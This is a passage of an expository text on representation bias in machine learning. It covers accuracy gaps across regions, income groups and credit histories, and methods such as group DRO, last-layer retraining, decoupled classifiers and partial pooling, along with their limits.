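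The gap tripled partly because equal proportional improvements widen a gap measured in percentage points. If a weak model recognises 10% of the objects in European homes and 5% in African homes, and a better one recognises 30% and 15%, the gap grows from 5 points to 15, although the better model is three times as accurate in both places. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting a model's performance on unfamiliar data, found a similar pattern on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. The models that the method favoured were more accurate for every income group by roughly the same proportion, so they gained more percentage points on richer homes. Newer models are therefore more useful to poor households than older ones were, but they are still less accurate for poor households than for rich ones.

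A small amount of suitable data can help more than a larger model. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network, using photographs from Dollar Street. On new Dollar Street photographs, accuracy rose from 23% to 77%, and the gap between regions fell from 17 points to 5. Some of that gain must come from learning Dollar Street's labeling conventions. The result on GeoDE is more convincing because the network was not trained on any GeoDE photographs. Accuracy there rose from 65% to 77%, and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. Since the earlier layers had not changed, they must already have captured much of what distinguishes these objects.

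### What English captions leave out

Recent vision-language models, which handle both images and text, learn from billions of captioned pictures on the web, but the data is still geographically unbalanced. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined captions about common things, such as houses and roads, in three large collections. In one, 15 countries accounted for 77% of the captions that named a place. Across all three, a country's share of the captions correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). African countries appeared in 3.8% of captions and South American countries in 1.8%.

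Developers often make the imbalance worse by keeping only images with English captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by training the same kind of model on three versions of a Google dataset. Each model was trained on 10 billion image–caption pairs, so only the mixture of images and languages differed. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Captions in the training data | Household objects (Dollar Street) | Landmarks worldwide | ImageNet |
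|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 48.5% | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| All languages | 48.8% | 46.2% | 66.8% |
| All languages, translated into English | 50.0% | 49.5% | 68.2% |

The model trained on English captions mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. It also did worse on poor homes, recognising 29.9% of objects in households with under $200 a month and 62.4% in the richest group. Training on all the images, with translated captions, cut this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4, so English-only filtering explains some of the gap, but most of it has other causes.

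The table also shows why developers keep the filter. The model trained only on English captions is the best of the three on ImageNet but the worst on household objects and landmarks, so a developer who compares them on ImageNet will choose it. Removing the filter also reduced accuracy on Dollar Street photographs from North America and Europe.

Pouget and colleagues avoided most of that trade-off by training a model on the translated worldwide data for the first half of the time and on English captions for the second half. It scored 45.3% on landmarks and 70.7% on ImageNet, slightly better on both than the model trained only on English captions. Reversing the order raised the landmark score to 48.3% but lowered the ImageNet score to 68.1%.

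### Thin credit files

Missing data is a harder problem for lenders than for developers of image recognisers, who can improve their models by collecting more photographs. Lenders often lack the applicant's own borrowing history, which a credit score uses to predict whether someone will repay. People who have had few loans, or have borrowed for only a few years, have what lenders call a thin file, which contains little information for this prediction.

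Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied how much this matters for mortgages in the United States. They linked the credit records of 50 million people to information on income and to estimates of race and ethnicity from names and addresses. Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so the researchers checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, in the following two years.

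A widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted these defaults less well for some groups. Its area under the ROC curve was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. The difference between thin and thick credit files was larger, with an area of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

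To find the cause of the accuracy gap, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants. Using a separate model for each group had almost no effect on the gap, and neither did giving the smaller groups more weight in training. This is good evidence against aggregation bias, because separate models should have narrowed the gap if the same credit history meant different things in different groups. Differences in the credit files, such as their length and any past defaults, accounted for 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

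The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some of them had borrowed from payday lenders, whose loans often do not appear in ordinary credit records, but adding data on those loans did not help. Another possibility is that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings, which would make a first default harder to predict from any record of past borrowing.

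*Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) found that a machine learning model was more accurate than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled poor data better. This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's findings if a better model helps people with thin files but still predicts less accurately for them than for people with long histories. But it does count against their claim that more advanced prediction cannot fix the noise.

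Some people have no credit score. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025), a report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, estimates that 2.7% of American adults had no credit record in 2020. Another 9.8% had a record that was too short or too old to score. The report also corrects a widely cited figure for 2010, lowering the estimated share of adults without a record from 11% to 5.8%. Most of the difference were people who had a record that could not be scored.

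### How a noisy score leads to a rejection

A noisy score can be too high as often as too low, so it may seem that the errors should cancel out. They do not, because a sensible lender gives less weight to a less reliable score and relies more on the average applicant. Blattner and Nelson model this with a standard formula, which for a single score is

estimate = average + (score − average) × V ÷ (V + N)

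Here *V* is the variance of true creditworthiness among a group's applicants, and *N* is the variance of the noise in their scores. Suppose the average is 0, *V* is 1, and the lender approves anyone with an estimate of at least 1. Two applicants from different groups each have a score of 1.5. If the noise in the first group has a standard deviation of 0.5, *N* is 0.25, the estimate is 1.2 and the lender approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. At that ratio, the standard deviation in the second group would be 1.1, so *N* is 1.21, the estimate is 0.68 and the lender refuses the loan.

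The formula also raises the estimates for people with low scores, but only towards the average. When the average applicant falls below the lender's threshold, as in this example, the increase does not get people with low scores a loan.

In the simulated mortgage market, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of other applicants. Making the score equally precise for both groups raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points and closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from applicants whom a fully informed lender would have approved. The rest of the gap remained because the simulation left differences in actual default risk unchanged.

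For low-income applicants, equal precision raised approvals by only 0.8 points. One reason is that better information also revealed that some applicants lenders had been approving were too risky. This estimate is also less certain because the researchers had weaker evidence about which low-income applicants were close to the threshold.

People who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying one, so their next score will be noisy too. This resembles the earlier simulation in which badly served users left and took their data with them, except that here the lender turns people away. Blattner and Nelson conclude that excluded groups need more opportunities to generate credit data.

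### Poverty maps from satellite images

Governments and aid agencies also make decisions about places with few records. Household surveys are the usual way to find out where poor people live, but they cover only some areas. Researchers therefore train models on surveyed areas to predict wealth from satellite images, then apply them to areas without a survey. The resulting maps have helped direct social assistance in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

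In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023), Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock tested the method in ten countries. They trained on three quarters of the surveyed areas and predicted the wealth of the rest. They then compared the predicted and surveyed wealth rankings and simulated an aid programme for the poorest fifth. The table gives the range of results across the countries.

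| Areas compared | Rank correlation with surveyed wealth | Share of the poorest fifth found |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.71–0.83 | 54–71% |
| Urban areas only | 0.51–0.74 | 46–65% |
| Rural areas only | 0.40–0.82 | 38–73% |

The maps work better for whole countries because much of their accuracy comes from distinguishing towns from countryside. Towns are richer on average and easy to recognise from above. A map that rated every town as rich and every village as poor would look fairly accurate nationally, but would be useless for choosing between two villages. Malawi's programme paid cash in urban areas, so a map's national accuracy would have been a poor guide to how well it could target the payments.

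Two kinds of error have opposite effects on how a national programme divides aid between rural and urban areas. First, predictions from limited information tend towards the average, as with noisy credit scores, so poor rural areas look richer than they are. In eight of the ten countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, rural areas got 1 to 5 percentage points less of the simulated aid than the survey data would have given them. Second, a model that treats buildings and roads as signs of wealth misses poor people in cities. This error seemed to be the larger one in the Philippines and the United States, where rural areas got 2 to 3 points too much.

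Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections. The first adds one fixed amount to all urban predictions and a different one to all rural predictions, so that the average for each matches the surveys. This helped in many countries, but it moves aid towards rural areas, so it can make the error worse where the map already misses the urban poor. The second sets separate cut-offs for urban and rural areas, based on how many poor areas of each kind the surveys found. This brought the split of aid between urban and rural areas close to correct in every country, but it does not improve the choice of areas within each kind.

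Both corrections need a reliable record of which areas are urban. Neither helped much when urban areas were predicted from the satellite images instead, because the wealth model already had that information from the images.

The study used one fairly simple way of turning images into numbers, and more capable models might find subtler signs of poverty. But *CityLens* (2025) tested 17 large vision-language models on predicting social and economic indicators from satellite and street-level images, and they still had great difficulty making accurate predictions across different regions.

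### Fairness in India

The studies above could measure gaps because their data already divided people by income, region or race. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual methods for finding and correcting unfairness rest on Western assumptions that often fail in India. They draw on 36 interviews and a study of how people discuss the algorithms in use there.

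An audit that compares people by race, a common choice in the United States, would not reveal whether a system works worse for lower castes, because it does not identify people's caste. Sambasivan and colleagues found that social and economic conditions can also make the data unreliable. For example, if a family shares one phone, its records mix several people's behaviour. People without phones leave no such records, and reweighting the data cannot add them.

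The third difficulty is that finding a problem with fairness methods is of little use unless developers feel obliged to respond and the people affected can make them do so. Sambasivan and colleagues report that developers appeared to apply double standards and that people often embraced AI without questioning it. They warn that adapting fairness measures to India could be "window dressing" where oppressed communities have little influence over the models. They want better data, but also more power for those communities. Interviews can reveal such problems but cannot show how common they are or how many errors they cause.

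*IndicFairFace* (2026) tested several families of public vision-language models by having each model retrieve the 500 best matches for an Indian person from a collection of Indian faces. In three of the families, 45% to 50% of the matches came from five of India's 36 states and territories, including Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu. Five would supply about 14% if all had equal shares. Faces from north-eastern states such as Nagaland and Mizoram appeared one to three times per model, and sometimes not at all.

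This test measured only retrieval, so it does not show that any product makes more mistakes about people from the north-east. But developers build other systems on models of this kind, and those systems may inherit the same narrow representation of what Indians look like. Developers could correct the retrieval results with a balanced set of faces, though by Sambasivan and colleagues' argument, someone from Nagaland would still have no way to challenge a system that failed to recognise them.

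## Training one model for the worst-served group

Developers who cannot collect more data can still change what a model learns from the data they have. Several methods train one set of parameters for everyone but give badly served groups more influence than they have when training minimises the average loss. These methods help when a model performs poorly on a group but could perform well on it. They cannot supply missing information, and if the groups follow different rules that the model cannot represent, they only change how the model trades performance on one group against performance on another.

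### Reweighting and resampling

The simplest method, reweighting, multiplies each example's loss by a weight that is larger for rarer groups:

weight of an example = 1 ÷ its group's share of the training data

In the earlier example of a million people, group A makes up 90% of the data and group B 10%, so each person in A gets a weight of 1.1 and each person in B a weight of 10. This gives both groups the same total weight, so training minimises the plain average of the two group errors. The original model has errors of 2% and 20%, which average 11%, and the revised model has errors of 1% and 28%, which average 14.5%. Reweighting therefore selects the original model instead of the revised one that ordinary training selected.

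Resampling has a similar effect. The developer repeats examples from small groups or discards examples from large ones until the groups are balanced. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) describes it as a simple and effective baseline, though repeating examples adds no new people to the dataset and discarding them wastes data.

Weighting groups equally can still leave a high error on the worst-served group, because some groups are harder to fit than others. A harder group may need more weight than an easier one, regardless of their sizes.

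### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let the weights change during training. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, looks for the model that does best on the least favourable mixture of the groups. That mixture always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the aim is to minimise

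max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*)

Training starts with equal weights and repeats four steps, usually on a small random batch of examples:

1. Measure each group's loss.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(step size × loss).
3. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 0.8, and the step size is 1. Step 2 gives 0.5 × 1.22 = 0.61 and 0.5 × 2.23 = 1.11. Dividing by the total of 1.72 gives weights of about 0.35 and 0.65. If the losses stayed the same, the next round would give 0.23 and 0.77. Weight keeps moving to the second group as long as its loss is higher. The developer needs to know each person's group during training, but the finished model does not use that information.

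Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answer for most training examples but has no real connection to it. In Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most water birds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images belong to the rarest group. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the rarest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" often accompany a contradiction but don't reliably indicate one.

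Sampling the groups equally raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 48% to 83% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 91% and 89%. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training (65% against 66%) because it overemphasised a rare group. Group DRO reached 78%. It lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points compared with ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for simple models whose loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), some set of fixed weights gives the same result, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. In a toy example with two data points, the best model had a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights produced a model with a worst loss of 1.0.

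### Why large networks need strong regularisation

Group DRO relies on differences in training loss between groups, and a large network can remove those differences by fitting every training example almost perfectly. Every group's loss is then near zero, so the method has nothing left to correct, even though the network may still fail on new members of a rare group.

The remedy is regularisation, which here means stopping the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried a penalty on large parameters, 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong as usual, and early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

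| Regularisation | Ordinary training: training data | Ordinary training: new data | Group DRO: training data | Group DRO: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone makes the worst group's result worse. A regularised network can no longer fit every training example, and ordinary training concentrates the errors in the rare group because errors there add little to the average loss. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, and regularisation ensures that the improvement carries over to new data.

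Small groups still tend to have a larger gap between training and test results. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding *C*/√*n* to each group's training loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant the developer tunes. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

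### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network, which may be unnecessary. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and it was 74% accurate for the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, its accuracy rose to 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

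They therefore kept the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small balanced dataset. To build it, they kept all the held-out examples from the smallest group and cut the other groups to the same size. They repeated this with ten different random selections and averaged the resulting layers. Reusing the original training data for this step worked less well.

The table compares worst-group accuracy on four datasets. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic online comments, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. The Just Train Twice method looks for neglected examples without needing group labels in the training data.

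| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Held-out data | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| New last layer | Held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and held-out data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Retraining only the last layer does about as well as group DRO with far fewer group labels, and takes minutes on one GPU. However, it works only if the earlier layers already contain the information the badly served group needs, and it leaves the spurious information in those layers. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that on medical data the method could help the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious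 correlations. *BiasFlow* (2026) warns that high worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network's earlier layers have stopped encoding the misleading feature.

### Training without group labels

Many developers do not know which group each person belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues assume a minimum group size instead of relying on a list of groups. If every group makes up at least a share α of the population, no group's loss can exceed the worst loss over all populations within a certain statistical distance of the training data. That distance is (1/α − 1)², which is 16 for a smallest share of 20% and 361 for 5%. Protecting smaller groups therefore requires training for more extreme populations, many of which correspond to no real group.

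The method ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and, for the rest, squares the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, examples with losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1. Training therefore concentrates on the people the model serves worst, regardless of which group they belong to.

In the simulation described earlier, where badly served users left until one group had almost disappeared, this method kept accuracy at about 80% for both groups. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested it on an autocomplete program for tweets in African American and standard American English. They paid 1,000 people to copy tweets with the program's help, then used their answers to simulate how the user base would change. For African American English tweets, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people willing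 to keep using the program from 70% to 85%. Results for standard English fell slightly. The participants copied assigned tweets, so their answers are weaker evidence of how people would judge the program in their own dialect.

The method assumes that a high loss is a sign of neglect, but a wrong label can also cause a high loss. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can look just like a minority group. They also consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it protects may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

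Later methods try to find the groups. Just Train Twice uses a first network to identify examples likely to belong to neglected groups, then gives them more weight when training a second. *ProME* (2026) infers substitute groups from the training data. Both still use real group labels in held-out data to choose the final model. Every method compared in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also relied on group labels for that choice, including those designed to work without them.

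In *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024) prove a bound on calibration error for unlabelled groups that form clusters in the inputs. Their algorithm makes calibrated predictions for all plausible ways of dividing people into clusters, without having to choose one. Over *T* predictions, its total calibration error for any group grows roughly as √*T*, compared with *T*^(2/3) for an algorithm that identifies the clusters first. Ignoring constants, a million predictions would give a total error of 1,000 rather than 10,000. But the proof assumes that the same inputs predict the same outcome in every cluster, so the guarantee does not cover cases of aggregation bias.

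### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

The methods above did well on a few datasets that researchers often choose for their strong spurious correlations. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a broader test of over 10,000 models, trained with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets: six of images, two of text and four of medical records or X-rays. As mentioned earlier, none of the algorithms in this test helped groups missing from the training data.

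Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways training data can mislead a model. The table gives examples from Nadis's account of the study and shows how rebalancing the data for different parts of the network changed worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training.

| Problem | Example | Earlier layers rebalanced | Last layer rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | All cows stand on grass and all camels on sand | −0.3 | +8.1 |
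| Class imbalance | 1,000 healthy patients for every sick one | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | 100 men with pneumonia for every woman with it | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalisation | Men with pneumonia but no women with it | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Attribute imbalance is the closest of the four to representation bias, and the methods did little for it. In the Boston collection of chest X-rays, where Yang and colleagues identified only attribute imbalance, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.6%, and the best of the other algorithms reached 68.7%. In the Stanford collection of chest X-rays, which also had class imbalance, training a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. A developer should therefore not expect the methods' success on water birds or blond men to carry over to a group that simply has too few examples.

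These two results come from the hardest setting, in which the algorithms had no group labels and could balance only the classes, such as sick and healthy. Methods designed to use group labels, including group DRO, performed much better when the training data included them.

Choosing the final model mattered as much as choosing the algorithm. A developer typically trains a model with many settings, saves versions along the way and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. When Yang and colleagues stopped training at the point of highest overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy was on average 15 points below the best they could have reached, and 31 points below it on the Stanford X-rays. Choosing a model this way can undo the gains from worst-group training, because it again favors models that do well on the majority.

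If held-out data has group labels, the developer can choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. If not, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy for the worst class is a good substitute. Choosing by it lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points on average. Some algorithms depend heavily on how the model is chosen. On CelebA, Just Train Twice reached 81% worst-group accuracy in Kirichenko and colleagues' table, where group labels guided the tuning. In Yang and colleagues' test without those labels, it reached 48%, which was below ordinary training.

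Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct). Such a model may find more of a group's sick patients by raising more false alarms. In medical screening, an extra scan usually does less harm than a missed cancer, so Yuzhe Yang's statement to Nadis that one should "never trade precision for accuracy" seems too strong there.

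### Pretrained models and recent comparisons

Most models now start from a network that someone else pretrained on a large general dataset. Yang and colleagues found that larger and more varied pretraining datasets consistently raised worst-group accuracy on images, so part of the solution may lie in the pretrained network rather than the training method. But Alloula and colleagues' experiments showed that balancing the groups after pretraining does not always help.

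Group DRO has performed well against newer methods. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) compared it with retraining the last layer and with two methods made for the pretrained model CLIP. Group DRO had the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA and was competitive on Waterbirds, though the results varied a good deal because the worst group was small.

Recent methods for tabular data have reduced the need for group labels. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapted pretrained models to five tabular benchmarks. Its method's worst-group accuracy averaged 72.6% when it estimated the groups itself and 73.7% when it had the true groups. Group DRO averaged 71.8% with the true groups. Estimating the groups lowered accuracy by only about one point, so many developers could train without group labels.

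A weakness of all these methods is that they assume a group's makeup does not change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the makeup of the smallest group between training and testing, for example by altering the mix of bird species. Most existing methods then lost much of their worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of one method fell by about 35%, though it had slightly beaten the paper's own method on the original data. A small group's few training examples may not represent its other members, and giving those examples more weight does not fix this.

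### The levelling-down objection

Unlike the methods above, many fairness methods require that some error rate be equal across groups. A model can meet this requirement by levelling down, as described earlier.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested a range of such methods, along with common techniques such as oversampling, on CelebA. The models recognised attributes such as eyeglasses, and the groups were men and women. Every existing method reduced accuracy, averaged over 13 attributes, for the group that was already worse off, compared with the same model without the method. Most narrowed the gap between the groups only because they reduced accuracy even more for the better-off group.

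Their explanation starts from the same fact that makes unregularised group DRO fail, which is that a large network makes almost no errors on its training images. Its error rates on those images are already equal across groups, so a rule that equalises them has nothing to correct. The gap arises on new images. A method can still appear to succeed by disrupting training and making the classifier less accurate, since a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates for every group.

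Smaller models behave differently because they still make errors on the training data, so training can reduce one group's errors by increasing another's. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) studied tabular tasks and found that fairness methods mostly improved results for the disadvantaged group while worsening them for the advantaged group. Depending on the method, the true positive rate rose significantly for the disadvantaged group in 22% to 88% of tasks and fell substantially for the advantaged group in 25% to 63%.

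Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that even this kind of exchange often includes needless harm. They imagine a system that misses more lung cancers in Black patients than in White patients. Suppose it detects 70% of cancers in Black patients and 90% in White patients. The developers can change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which raises detection to 80% but causes some false alarms. To close the rest of the gap, they can change more of these predictions, or they can change uncertain "high risk" predictions for White patients to "low risk". The second option usually reduces overall accuracy less, so maximising accuracy subject to equal detection leads to it. This leaves more White patients with undetected cancer without helping any Black patient.

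Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, performance rose for one group and fell for the other. Reporting only the difference between the groups would hide the fall. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that equality may sometimes justify a loss, but argue that developers rarely collect the evidence needed to show that it does. A loss may also be unavoidable where places are limited, since a clinic with 100 appointments can offer more to one group only by offering fewer to another.

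### Minimising the worst error without requiring equality

Minimising worst-group error avoids the main objection, because it does not reward a smaller gap for its own sake. Consider three models:

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Gap | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 15% |
| Equalised | 15% | 15% | 0 points | 15% |
| Improved | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 12% |

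Minimising worst-group error selects the improved model, which is better for both groups, whereas requiring equal errors allows only the equalised one. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by worst-group error. In one of their experiments, they generated synthetic photographs for whichever group was doing worst on held-out data. With men and women as the groups, worst-group accuracy rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23 to 25 points, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the better model.

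The gain was larger when the groups combined sex with the correct answer, such as men without eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy then rose from 62% to 68%, and overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. According to *OxonFair* (2024), methods that minimise the worst group's loss can produce results indistinguishable from ordinary training for groups such as men and women. These methods have more room to change the result when the groups also include the correct answer.

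The reply has limits. Worst-group error is 15% for both the original and the equalised model, so the criterion ranks them equally, although group A is far better off with the original. A developer can break such ties by choosing the model with the lower average error. The criterion also ranks a model with 11.9% error in both groups above the improved model, even though it nearly triples group A's error to reduce group B's by a tenth of a percentage point. Hashimoto and colleagues, who take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls's principle of maximising the welfare of the worst-off group, note that critics of Rawls object to this extreme caution. The reply also fails if someone turns the criterion back into a demand for equality. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) shows that requiring the worst-off members of each group to be equally well off can make them all worse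 off.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure to protect. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) observes that worst-group training treats all harm as a lack of accuracy, whereas a cancer patient is harmed mainly by a missed diagnosis. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum for the rate that matters, such as detecting at least 85% of cancers in every group, and raising the rate for any group that falls short. A model could meet that minimum by sending everyone for further tests, some of which are dangerous, so the developer also has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

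## Separate or adapted models for each group

When the relationship between inputs and outcomes differs between groups, as in the earlier example with two slopes, one set of parameters may not predict well for every group, however it is trained. A group-aware model uses a person's group either as an extra input or to choose between sets of parameters.

### Decoupled classifiers

Adding the group as an input is the simplest option, but it may not be enough. *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) describes two groups in which the same input has opposite meanings. A positive value means the right answer is "yes" for the majority and "no" for the minority. A single linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs, must give this input the same weight in both groups, even if group membership is also an input. It therefore cannot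 exceed 50% accuracy in both groups at once, while a separate linear classifier for each group would make no mistakes.

Their method, decoupling, has three steps:

1. Split the training data by group.
2. For each group, train a series of classifiers that say "yes" to different numbers of people, keeping the most accurate one for each number.
3. Try every combination of one classifier per group, and keep the combination with the lowest joint loss.

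With two groups of 100 people, there are at most 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations to try. The joint loss is a single score for the whole combination, so it can count differences between groups as well as errors. One version for two groups is

(1 − λ) × (error in A + error in B) + λ × (difference between the two errors)

The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1. At 0.5 the formula equals the larger of the two errors, so minimising it minimises worst-group error. Above 0.5 it can reward levelling down. With λ at 0.8, for example, errors of 15% in both groups score 0.06, while errors of 4% and 12% score 0.096, so the procedure selects the pair that is worse for both groups. An earlier and longer version of the paper, *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017), compares this to a teacher who closes a gap in a class by deliberately misteaching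 the stronger students.

### Less data for each model

The disadvantage of separate models is that each one learns only from its own group's data. On the earlier learning curve, where the error is 5% + 2/√*n*, a pooled model trained on 10,000 people has an error of 7% if one rule fits everyone. If those people are divided into 20 equal groups, each separate model has 500 examples and an error of about 14%. Separate models are then worthwhile for a group only if sharing a rule would raise its error by more than about 7 points.

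Training a separate model for each group leaves each model with less data. Dwork and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each group's classifier also learn from the other groups' examples, at a lower weight. The weight ranges from 0, which gives fully separate models, to 1, which gives a single pooled model. The developer tries several weights and keeps the one that works best for the group on held-out data.

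They tested this on 47 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no attribute to stand in for the group. The method reduced the error on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. On some datasets, however, separate models trained without the borrowed examples did significantly worse than a single linear model with the group as an input, even though every group had at least 100 examples.

### Partial pooling

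Statisticians have long used a similar compromise, called partial pooling. It combines an estimate from the group's own data with an estimate from everyone's:

estimate = n/(n + k) × group's own estimate + k/(n + k) × pooled estimate

Here *n* is the number of people in the group, and *k* is the group size at which the two estimates get equal weight. Suppose that *k* is 80, that 10% of the whole population has a disease, and that 15% of the people sampled from a group have it:

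| People sampled from the group | Weight on the group's own estimate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 11% |
| 80 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 720 | 0.9 | 14.5% |

The value of *k* depends on how much people differ within groups compared with how much the groups differ from one another. *Multilevel linear models*, a chapter of Gelman and Hill's textbook on regression, gives a formula equivalent to

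k = variance within groups ÷ variance between groups

*k* is large when members of the same group vary widely, because a small sample then gives an imprecise estimate for the group, and small when the groups are far apart, because the pooled estimate is then a poor guide to any one of them. In the disease example, the variance within a group is about 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so a *k* of 80 means the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points.

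*Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling* (Gelman, 2004) compared the three approaches on measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 houses in 85 Minnesota counties. The typical prediction error (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.84 for a pooled model, 0.86 for separate county models and 0.79 for partial pooling. The separate models did worst because some counties had very few measurements; the county with the highest average had only two. In the textbook's analysis of the same data, *k* is about 5, so that county's own average would get a weight of about a quarter.

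Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average across groups, but not for every group. If the true rate in the group of 20 is 15%, the combined estimate of 11% is too low, and its members are disadvantaged because their group is small. Lenders' caution about thin credit files similarly disadvantages people because there is little data about them. Partial pooling also needs several groups to estimate how much groups usually differ, so data divided only into men and women provides little information for that estimate.

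### Two tests for each group

None of these methods guarantees that using the group will help everyone. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose two tests that a set of group models should pass:

- **Rationality.** Each group's model is at least as accurate for that group as a pooled model that ignores group membership.
- **Envy-freeness.** Each group's model is at least as accurate for that group as any other group's model would be.

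Members of some group would do better on average by withholding their group if a model fails the first test, or by lying about it if the model fails the second. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes this approach as aiming for models that most people would keep if they could choose among them. Both tests compare group averages, so a model can pass them and still be worse for some members of a group.

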